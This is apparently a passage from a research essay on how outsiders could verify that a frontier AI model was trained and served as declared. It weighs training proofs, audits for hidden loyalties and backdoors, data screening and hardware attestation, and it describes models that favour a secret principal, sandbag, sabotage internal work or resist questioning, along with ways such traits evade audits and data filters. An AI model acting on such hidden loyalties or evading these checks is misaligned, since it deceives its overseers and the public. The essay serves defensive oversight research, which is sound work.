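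Much of this overhead probably comes from making different kinds of hardware produce the same results. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) required repeatable results only on identical hardware. Making results repeatable in this way slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. A verifier with the same chips as the project could therefore check a run that had taken only slightly longer than usual. But Gensyn wanted anyone to be able to take part, and few members of the public own an H100.

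Repeating the whole run on a single H100 would take more than three and a half years, so Donaghy and colleagues divide the work among many people. Anyone can download a checkpoint and the audit program, replay a step on their own computer and certify the result. If volunteers certify every step, together they have checked the entire run. The program does the work of the cluster's 48 chips one after another and combines their results in the same order as the cluster did. Most steps took the cluster about 28 seconds, so replaying one would take roughly 22 minutes on an H100 and much longer on a laptop.

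The volunteers need some coordination. If they made 80,957 checks but each chose a step at random, many would pick the same steps and about 37% of the steps would go unchecked. Certificates can also be false, since a faction could recruit or invent volunteers who certify steps without running them. Because the arithmetic is exact, anyone can settle a false alarm by rerunning the disputed step. A false pass is more dangerous because it gives nobody a reason to look again, so several unconnected people should check each step.

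Donaghy and colleagues do not report how many steps outsiders have certified. Gensyn's library of fixed-order operations is also proprietary, so auditors must depend on the company for a central part of the test.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma wanted checks cheap enough for ordinary research, where few readers can afford to repeat a training run. Their system, Training Witnesses, replays steps on the trainer's own machines during the run, so differences between kinds of hardware matter much less.

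At every training step, a program running alongside records hashes of the data and a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. Hashing billions of weights each time would be slow, so the program multiplies each block of weights by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashes the much smaller product, called a sketch. Liu and Sharma prove that changing only a few weights would almost surely change the sketch. A change that left the sketch intact would have to alter many weights, which makes a replay more likely to expose it.

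The program signs each record and links it to the previous one by a hash. Each signing key works for only one record, so nobody can sign an altered version later. Once the record of a step is complete, a random number calculated from it determines whether the program replays the step. In the published tests, it replayed 1% of steps. The trainer must register each run in advance, and an abandoned run counts as a failure, so a cheat cannot keep restarting until the checks happen to miss the altered steps.

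Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, split across two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens, one four-thousandth of Open-1B's run. They also inserted, removed and swapped training sequences evenly throughout the run, in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The checks caught nearly all of these changes.

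An outsider can verify the finished record on one processor core without seeing the training data or method, but needs the starting and final weights. A closed project would have to show both sets to somebody it trusts.

The weak point is the program that does the recording. It runs on the trainer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer fully controls everything else on them. To protect the program, they scramble its code and hide its keys inside. Their engineering assumption is that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it unnoticed. Companies use similar techniques to stop people copying films and games, and determined people have often defeated them. This protection may be good enough for an academic leaderboard, where cheats have little to gain, but a faction of skilled engineers with a frontier company's resources is a much more serious opponent.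 Liu and Sharma describe a stronger version that replaces the assumption with a cryptographic proof, but the fast version they measured relies on the scrambled program. Evidence signed by the chip might also help, but outsiders would then have to trust the chip's maker.

### How many steps to replay

If a verifier replays each step with probability p, and a faction has altered m steps, the chance of replaying at least one altered step is

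1 − (1 − p)^m.

| Steps altered | 1% of steps replayed | 10% replayed | 50% replayed | All replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 460 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |

These figures assume that nobody can predict which steps the verifier will choose, and that a replay always exposes an alteration.

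In a run as long as Open-1B's, 460 steps are less than 0.6% of the total. Replaying one step in a hundred is therefore a very good way to detect large-scale cheating, such as leaving out an entire source of data, but a very bad way to detect a single altered step. If an observer initially puts the chance of tampering at 5%, a clean 1% sample lowers that estimate to about 0.05% when the suspected change covers 460 steps, but only to 4.95% when it covers one.

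Changing a single step is enough to matter, since most of Open-1B's steps contained 4.7 million tokens each and a handful of undeclared examples would be a tiny part of one. To have a 99% chance of catching a change to one step, the verifier has to replay 99% of the run. Even if ten steps were altered, it would have to replay 37% for the same chance. Reliably catching very small changes therefore requires replaying all or nearly all of the run.

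Checking an entire training run takes about as much computing power as the original training. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this for every developer would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. The expense may be reasonable for a model powerful enough to help someone seize a state, and for short, inexpensive training stages. Companies seem unlikely to do it for every model.

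### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. For training, this means proving that a model was trained correctly on a committed dataset while revealing nothing more about the model or the dataset (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025, *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*). Such a proof would let the verifier check the whole training run without repeating it.

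To build such a proof, the prover turns the calculation into equations and commits to every intermediate value. The verifier then asks random questions that a prover who committed to a false value will almost certainly fail. Much of training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of a billion terms in about 30 short rounds of questions.

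A successful proof would be very strong evidence that the model came from the declared training run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) states that such a proof rules out swapped examples, skipped or reordered updates and changed settings, except with negligible probability. Verifying a proof usually takes seconds or less.

Producing the proof is far slower. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving as many steps as Open-1B's, one after another, would take more than two years, even though the network is less than a hundredth of Open-1B's size. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives a time of two to four minutes per step for low-rank fine-tuning of models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as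 long as the step itself. Low-rank fine-tuning trains only a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Xia and colleagues explain that the proof takes so many computing resources because it has to account for every intermediate value and uses exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips handle poorly. Proving a single fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on one chip only because the software goes through the model layer by layer.

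Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving a model's test score instead of how it was trained. The project commits to its weights, the auditor chooses test texts, and the project proves the committed model's score on them. The main calculations take 41 to 59 seconds for models of a little over a billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, however long the training was. But a proved score doesn't show which data produced the model, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of provenance.

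Peigné and colleagues argue that proofs for frontier runs are still possible and have published a blueprint. The project commits to its data, its starting weights and a private description of its training method. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results from every layer of the model. Auditors attach devices to the cables between machines and hash the traffic, which makes it much harder for the project to document a run that never took place. The auditors then pick steps and entries at random, and the project proves that the chosen numbers follow from what it committed to. This system would check the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs perform, whereas existing systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic.

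The design is practical because it checks only 4,605 random entries from each table of numbers under test. The chance of missing every wrong entry is about 1 in 10^20 if 1% of the entries are wrong, but 63% if only 0.01% are.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that a project training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million, would pay 2% to 10% more for its training. Their example audit costs another $326,000 and includes full-step proofs for ten of the 100,000 training steps. Each proof takes seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and costs about $14,000, so proving every step would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times the training budget. It would be much cheaper to look for a very small change by replaying every step in the ordinary way, but the project would need a verifier it trusts with its secrets.

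Most of these figures are estimates, because nobody has built the system. Peigné and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving that the backward pass, which calculates the gradient in each training step, was computed correctly in the arithmetic GPUs use. They say nobody has done this for a full language model, and they plan to demonstrate it first on a model with only a million parameters. In June 2026 they expected a working proof of concept in about 36 months.

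### Reinforcement learning and secret data

Open-1B's audit covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a fixed dataset. Frontier models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. The model produces much of its own training data this way, so nobody can commit to the data in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that Choi and colleagues' protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning for this reason.

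A project could commit to the rules that generate the data instead. Peigné and colleagues suggest fixing the seeds for the model's attempts, so that a verifier can reproduce each attempt from the recorded weights. They would start with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as writing a program that passes its tests. If another model scores the attempts, the verifier needs evidence about that model's training too.

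Training tasks that involve the outside world, such as browsing websites or talking to people, are even harder to verify because a verifier cannot make the websites or people respond the same way again. The project can record the responses and commit to the recording, but a replay will not show whether the recording is genuine.

This is a serious gap. Even a flawless audit of pretraining would not check later training, which strongly influences whose instructions a model follows and how it treats them.

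Large training runs are harder to verify. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. The blueprint does not yet cover these models, or runs spread over several data centres. Chips also make occasional silent errors, and Peigné and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 of them in a run the size of Llama 3.1's. Each error could make a legitimate training step fail an exact replay, and the verifier would have to distinguish that failure from tampering.

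Secrecy is another obstacle. Outsiders can audit Open-1B because its data are public, but frontier companies guard their data, code and weights closely, and Choi and colleagues' verifier needs access to all three. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes replaying random samples of committed records on computers with no outside connection, which would keep the data from leaking. But a few approved auditors would then have to do the work that Gensyn spreads among many volunteers, and the public would have to trust those auditors.

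Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually remove that choice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a company first proves that its committed data produced its committed model. Auditors can then ask questions about the data, and the company proves its answers without showing them any of it. According to Liang and colleagues, the training proof takes 328 seconds per step for a model of only 3.5 million parameters. Such proofs also usually reveal the training method, which is often a trade secret, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Peigné and colleagues designed their proofs to keep the method private.

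A project that overcame all of this and proved every step of every stage would settle the training claim but none of the other four. If the declared data had instilled a secret loyalty in the model, every step would still replay perfectly, though people searching for the loyalty would at least have a complete record of the data and code that could have caused it.

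## Searching a model and its data for hidden loyalties

Auditors can search a model for a secret loyalty by questioning it, comparing how it treats a possible principal with how it treats similar people, examining its internal activity, and reading its training data. The first two methods require only an ordinary account, but the others require access to the weights or the training data.

The difficulty of the search depends on the kind of loyalty hidden in the model. Banerjee and Aarne consider a general political slant the least worrying case, because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. A backdoor that responds to one phrase is harder to find, since nobody is likely to type the phrase by chance. The hardest case would be a model that looks for its own opportunities to help its principal and conceals what it is doing. Banerjee and Aarne thought models could not yet do this, but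 their judgement may already be out of date.

### Questioning the model

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, published by Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger in May 2026, reports the most direct test of whether audits can detect a secret loyalty. The test models, with up to 32 billion parameters, favoured one politician, called A in the paper. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them for A's benefit, the three main models encouraged violence or other extreme acts in about 70% of conversations. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme intent, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

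Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting a model to give itself away:

- asking it directly whom it serves;
- writing the start of its answer and letting it continue;
- writing the start of what looks like its private notes;
- giving it plain text to continue, outside the chat format;
- letting it write the user's messages as well as its own.

They repeated all five techniques at five levels of prior knowledge. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second, that some have secret loyalties. At the third, the auditor also knew what triggered the loyalty. At the fourth, the auditor knew the principal's name instead, and at the fifth, the auditor knew both. They collected 30 responses from each model for each technique at each level.

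No technique detected the loyalty in any model until the auditor knew the principal's name, even when the auditor knew the circumstances. With the name, the best detection rate was 17% (5 of 30 responses), from directly questioning a model with 7 billion parameters. Petri, an automated auditor that holds long test conversations, could not reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones until it had both the name and the circumstances.

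The early results of zero out of 30 are compatible with a true rate as high as 11%. The 17% is a share of responses, not of audits. If each response independently had a 17% chance of exposing the loyalty, 30 responses would almost certainly include at least one that did. But an auditor would have to recognise it, and models under this kind of pressure often invent secret objectives. Lamerton and Roger had to discard a third of the responses that their automated judge flagged, which they could do because they knew exactly what the loyalty was.

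Even with full knowledge, at the fifth level, Petri did not cleanly separate models with a loyalty from models without one. It brought out loyal-looking behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models, but also in 70% of its conversations with the smallest model before anyone had given it a loyalty.

### Screening the training data

Reading the data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations into ordinary ones in three proportions and had an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each mixture. The model rated how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5, without being told what to look for.

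| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, fell as the poison became rarer, but a single genuine alarm can be enough to start an investigation. The counts are tiny and allow only a rough estimate of the catch rate. At the three levels of poisoning, a random hundred conversations would contain about twelve, six and three poisoned ones, so the screening probably caught between a third and a half of them. It also flagged two harmless conversations each time, or about 2%.

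A frontier project's data would be much harder to screen. Souly and colleagues reported in October 2025 that about 250 documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In a dataset of 332 million documents, the size of Open-1B's, that is fewer than one in a million. A random sample would almost certainly contain none of them, so the auditor would have to screen every document. A screen that caught 40% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones would produce about 100 genuine alarms and 6.6 million false ones. Stricter second and third readings could reduce the number of false alarms, but each would also miss some of the poisoned documents.

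A hidden loyalty may leave more evidence in the training data than a simple backdoor does. In the same experiments, a backdoor tied to one fixed sentence took hold within 900 examples, while the loyalty needed a training set of about 60,000, though more skilful attackers might need fewer.

The poisoned conversations in this test also openly encouraged violence, which a careful reader would notice. Other poisoned data look harmless. Researchers have found that training data can pass a trait from one model to another without any visible sign in the text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that data-level defences are not enough. Some poisoned data get past even well-informed filters. An auditor could therefore read every document, including those that made the model loyal, and find nothing wrong.

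### Looking inside the model

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game. One group trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used during its training, and to conceal this. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams, which had the model's weights and training data, found the hidden objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. This is good evidence that access matters, but it comes from one model and four teams, and it cannot show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

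In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the test model on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. They trained it to resist questioning, and afterwards it almost never revealed its objective, even when the automated questioner had been given the objective. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one idea. One feature was active wherever the model exploited a scoring flaw, but it was also active on chemistry and other technical text. The researchers were unsure whether it would have helped anyone who did not already know the objective.

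In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

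Tools that read internal activity raised the agent's success rate by at most a few points on the easier models and lowered it by about four points on the hardest. Some of the tools' output sent the agent after false leads. At other times the agent had the right clue but did not understand what it meant.

One successful audit on AuditBench closely resembles a search for a hidden loyalty. The audited model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and no tool that read the model's internal activity helped. But when the auditing agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs.

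The best tools in AuditBench worked only with text, not the model's weights, but they still needed more access than ordinary chat users have. They let the auditor write the start of the model's answer or prompt the model outside the chat format. Outsiders with a normal subscription would be closer to the 35.5%.

Newer methods train the model to describe its own learned behaviours. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) does this with a small add-on, which scored 59% on AuditBench and picked up some sign of the behaviour in 50 of the 56 models. Its closest competitor scored 53% in that comparison, but AuditBench's own figure for its best tool is 58%, so the improvement may be very small. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used the training data as well as the model and found all seven behaviours in their own test. They also found that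 the earlier add-on missed some behaviours altogether and reported wrong ones instead. Their version roughly halved the rate of false reports.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) describes a different method, in which the auditor trains a small part of the model towards a suspected behaviour and measures how fast the model learns it, as a clue to whether the behaviour was already there. The auditor must already have a behaviour in mind to test for.

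Nobody knows how well these results apply to a real faction's work. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that success can vary a lot with how researchers trained the test model, and that it is unclear whether the tools help with behaviours that arise naturally. According to *Pando* (2026), it is also hard to tell whether reading a model's internals reveals anything new, because in many tests an auditor could have learned the same secret by asking the model enough questions.

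### Audits that accuse the innocent

Every AuditBench model has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would accuse a clean model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this in a game that Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability, as a secretly loyal model might when working for anyone except its principal. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

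The auditing team had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internal activity, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging, largely because their odd behavior looked suspicious. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

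Training on a single worked example of the test task restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer could still use such training to undo any sandbagging without first knowing whether a model was doing it.

Anthropic's own audits did better on an easier problem. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one of its automated agents found seven of ten implanted behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models that sabotaged the company's internal work and two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to evade audits. A researcher working with the automated auditor identified all five models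 correctly within two hours.

On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when summarising about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious transcripts. All three models mostly sabotaged Anthropic's own work, so auditors without realistic examples of that work would have had a harder time. This matters for insider capture because a faction may care most about what a model does inside the company.

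### Loyalties that no audit could find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice. The paper studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires a firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one.

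Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in two settings, under different assumptions:

| What the auditor has | Which models | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to any questions the auditor chooses | Any classifier | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| The complete model and its training data | Two simple types, including networks with one hidden layer | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids, or about patterns buried in noise, are too hard to solve |

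In the second setting, the firm runs the declared procedure on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof does not cover today's language models, which have many layers and learn differently. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, but it also assumes that someone can hide a signal in ordinary text, and it deals with networks that their makers have deliberately scrambled. These theorems rule out a general guarantee that audits will find every backdoor, but they don't show that a backdoor in an ordinarily trained frontier model could go undetected by an auditor who has its weights.

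Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, a defender with the model's weights can work out the rule that triggers it, using no more labelled examples than the attacker used. The attacker's training procedure learned the rule from those examples, so the defender can run the same procedure and learn it too.

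But the defender needs inputs that trigger the backdoor, which an auditor starting from nothing doesn't have. Kaneko states that reconstructing a known backdoor is different from detecting an unknown one. Insiders may also be able to edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers, and the theorem covers neither.

Proof of training can help with the random numbers used to train the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply them, or that several independent servers generate them together. This works if the trainer contributes only computing power, but they consider the problem much harder when the trainer also contributes expertise, as an AI company does.

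Auditors may also be able to expose a hidden loyalty by staging a situation in which the model would act on it. An undetectable backdoor stays inactive until someone presents the key, but a model that is meant to serve its principal in many situations has to recognise those situations by itself.

### Testing principals by name

Knowing the principal's name raised the best detection rate among Lamerton and Roger's auditors from 0% to 17%. Auditors who don't know the name could test the model for loyalty to each of the roughly 25 high-priority principals on Banerjee's list.

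Auditors test a model for loyalty to a particular person by writing scenarios in which it could improperly help that person, then swapping in the names of similar people and comparing the results. Lamerton and Roger did this with politician A and four other politicians, collecting 50 responses for each. The model gave loyal responses 18% of the time for A and 4% to 8% of the time for the others.

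Testing more names makes a false alarm more likely. If the tests are independent and each innocent name has a probability a of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm among N innocent names is 1 − (1 − a)^N.

Suppose a clean model gives loyal-looking responses 6% of the time, whoever the person is. Any given name would then score at least 9 out of 50, as A did, about 0.27% of the time. The table shows the chance of at least one false alarm at this 6% rate and at two higher rates.

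| Innocent names tested | 5% per name | 1% per name | 0.27% per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72% | 22% | 7% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99% | 74% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

False alarms are manageable with Banerjee's short list, but with the longer list of 500 to 2,000 insiders, at least one is likely even under the strictest of these tests. Auditors can deal with this by running more conversations. If they ran 200 for each name and raised the alarm at 24 loyal responses, they would catch a principal with A's 18% rate about 99% of the time and accuse an innocent person about 0.1% of the time. For 2,000 names, this would take 400,000 conversations and produce about two false alarms, which a fresh round of tests would probably clear.

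Not knowing what to test is therefore a bigger obstacle than bad luck. The 18% result came from auditors who knew both the name and the circumstances that set the loyalty off. With only A's name, Petri found no meaningful difference between A and the other politicians. Auditors would have to try every name in every plausible situation, which Lamerton and Roger consider impractical. Testing 25 names in 1,000 situations, with 200 conversations for each pair, would take five million conversations, and the 0.1% error rate would produce about 25 false alarms. A large company could perhaps afford that, but thinking of the right situation may be harder than paying for the conversations.

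A model can also treat names differently for innocent reasons. Any test of this kind would have flagged Grok's searches for Musk's opinions, and more conversations would only have confirmed the pattern, so auditors would have had to investigate its cause. A test can also miss a loyalty if auditors choose the wrong names to compare. One of the test models had a looser loyalty that extended to politicians resembling A, and it favoured one of them in 9 of 17 conversations. An auditor who compared A with that politician might have seen little difference and cleared the model.

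The model's real principal may not be on the list of candidates tested. Suppose the list has a 60% chance of including the right name, and the test catches 90% of loyalties to people on it. The test then catches 54% of hidden loyalties overall, and a clean result lowers a 5% probability of a hidden loyalty to about 2.4%.

### What a clean report can claim

Auditors who find no secret loyalty in a model can honestly report that result, the methods they used and how often those methods worked on test models, but they cannot honestly claim that the model has no secret loyalty. Treutlein and colleagues set a good example by concluding only that Anthropic's audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. They leave subtler sabotage, deliberate concealment and models that recognise a test for future work.

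A useful report on loyalties would give the hash of the weights, the names and situations the auditors tried, and the rates of missed loyalties and false alarms on test models the auditors had not seen before. Readers could then use the catch rate in the calculation for a clean audit. Sometimes auditors can't give a defensible rate. Taylor and colleagues declined to estimate a rate from ten models and a single auditing team.

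A company should not supply the tools for its own audit. Many of these tools are AI models, and a faction that can alter the company's main model may also be able to alter its auditing model. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated the models in AuditBench and screened the data for Lamerton and Roger. That is reasonable when the models being examined are versions of Llama and Qwen, but an audit of Claude would need a different investigator.

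A faction with copies of the tests could also train its model to pass them. The replicated Anthropic test model was trained against one automated questioner and then resisted two other techniques absent from its training. Outside auditors therefore need some tests that the company has never seen. They should also repeat the search using models from several developers, the kind of cross-check that Banerjee proposed.

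## Hardware attestation of which model is running

An audit covers one file of weights, but customers get their answers from whatever model is running on the company's servers. A customer can check whether the running model is the audited one by comparing the auditors' report with an attestation, which is a chip's signed statement about the software and data loaded on it.

Chip makers developed attestation largely for privacy. It is part of confidential computing, in which a processor seals off part of a machine, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's administrators cannot read or change what runs inside. A hospital can use one to process patients' records on a cloud company's computers without trusting the company's staff. Confidential computing is useful against insider capture mainly because it stops administrators, including any faction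 of them, from changing the model.

### From the chip's key to the customer's check

Designs differ in detail, but a typical one works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The secret key never leaves the chip.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. The chip keeps a running measurement, where new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next piece). Only the same software in the same order gives the same final value.
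3. The measured program loads the model's weights and hashes them. It also creates a fresh pair of keys for talking to customers.
4. The customer's software sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the software measurement, the hash of the weights and the program's new public key. The random number proves that the report is not an old one.
5. The customer's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the software measurement against a published list, and the hash of the weights against the audit report. If everything matches, it encrypts the customer's question so that only that machine can read it.

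The customer now knows that a genuine chip of a specific make started a specific program, that this program reported a specific file of weights, and that the program holds the encryption key for the conversation. This is much better evidence for the serving claim than the company's word.

The chip verifies the weights only indirectly, because it measures the program and the program hashes the weights. Somebody therefore has to read the program's source code and confirm that it hashes the weights it actually uses, cannot load others afterwards and does not secretly add instructions to customers' messages. They also have to build the program from that source code and check that its measurement matches the published one. Without these checks, the customer knows which program is running but not what it does.

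The customer also has to trust the chip maker. The scheme in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) depends on the hardware's signing key staying secret and on the hardware measuring correctly. The customer must also trust the people who hold other keys, such as the key that approves new software or the key that unlocks an encrypted model. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that trusted execution environments "just shift who needs to be trusted".

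That shift can matter a lot. If Intel or Nvidia makes the chip and independent reviewers approve the program, a faction inside an AI company needs an accomplice elsewhere or a flaw that those outsiders missed. The faction may not need anyone else if the company approves its own software and holds all the other keys.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has the best-documented system of this kind in wide use. Since 2024, its Private Cloud Compute has answered requests that are too demanding for iPhones, iPads and Macs to handle on their own. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the system works, starting in the factory.

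Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. At the data centre, several Apple teams check the server against independent records while an observer from outside Apple watches. Apple then issues a certificate for keys tied to that server's chip, and users' devices send data only to servers with a valid certificate.

The server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine, and nobody can add code while it is running. Apple left out remote shells and debugging tools, which administrators normally use to access and change a server. It did this to protect users' data, but the restrictions would also hinder an administrator who wanted to tamper with a model.

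Apple records the measurements of all this code in an append-only public log. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. A faction that controlled Apple's signing key could still approve a bad release, but devices would not send requests to servers running it unless the faction also added it to the log, where it would stay.

Outsiders may have to wait to examine the software, however, because Apple publishes it within 90 days of the log entry, or when the related updates come out if that is sooner. A bad release could therefore harm users for weeks before anyone outside Apple could inspect it, although the log would preserve the evidence.

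Apple also made it hard to single out one user. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, a single-use credential authorises the request without identifying the user, and the software that picks the servers does not receive the user's identity. Apple designed these measures to guard against an attacker who steers a victim's data to a compromised server, but they would also hinder a faction that wanted to give a particular judge or minister a different model. The faction would have to change the model for many people at once, and the more people it affected, the more likely someone would notice.

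Researchers can inspect the releases, check the log's consistency and run the server software on a Mac, as Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover. But the Mac version runs demonstration models, and Apple's promise to log covered only code. Apple protects model files against alteration in the same way as code. This helps against intruders, but it does not show outsiders whether the model Apple chose to install has a secret loyalty or whether independent auditors have seen it.

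In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Nvidia's GPUs, Intel's processors and Google's own security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, an append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the system. For parts that could leak users' data if compromised, attestation relies on keys from at least two independent vendors. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple also built open-source software for the host machines, so that outsiders can inspect that layer.

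Because Apple's design spreads trust in the hardware over several companies, one flawed or dishonest chip maker is less likely to defeat the whole system. But Apple alone still approves the software, so the design is poorly suited to cases where the suspects are Apple's own executives.

### What Nvidia's chips and the AI companies attest

Most frontier models run on GPUs, usually Nvidia's. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs can sign reports about themselves. Nvidia's list of what these reports measure covers hardware settings, firmware, the state of the chip as it starts and runs, and small programs that the driver loads onto it, but not the model's weights. A verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

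Most of the software that handles them isn't either. In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer was told that Nvidia's check does not directly cover the driver on the main processor. A GPU report shows that the GPU is genuine and properly configured. The main processor's attestation has to cover the driver, the operating system and the program that loads the model. Intel therefore describes two independent verifiers, its own service for the processor and Nvidia's for the GPU.

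*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that combines reports from an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 with a verifiable software log, all on hardware that anyone can buy. The GPU itself is harder to scrutinize independently because Nvidia has not published full specifications, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes.

Nvidia's reference design is mostly meant to protect a model's provider from whoever owns the computers. The provider supplies a software image and encrypted weights, and a key service unlocks the weights only after attestation succeeds (Nvidia, *Architecture Summary*). Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious image from the model provider, a compromised administrator of the key service, and physical attack among the dangers that the design does not address. In a case of insider capture, the model provider is the suspect, so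 the standard design leaves out the main danger. To fix this, outsiders would have to approve the image and hold the key that unlocks the weights.

The frontier labs' own plans are also mainly about privacy:

- Anthropic published its design principles with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025. One idea in the paper would help against capture as well as theft. For the most dangerous models, the developer could keep the weights sealed from the start of pretraining, so that even their owner had no direct access. The paper deals with running models, though, and leaves sealed training aside.
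- Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on Google's own chips. For the first release, an outside auditor checked the design, and Google promised more transparency and attestation later. NCC Group (2025), which reviewed the system, noted that it relies on proprietary hardware and is centralised.
- OpenAI announced on 25 November 2026 that a small group of business customers was testing its Private Inference service. Prompts and answers stay encrypted while attested hardware processes them, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports.
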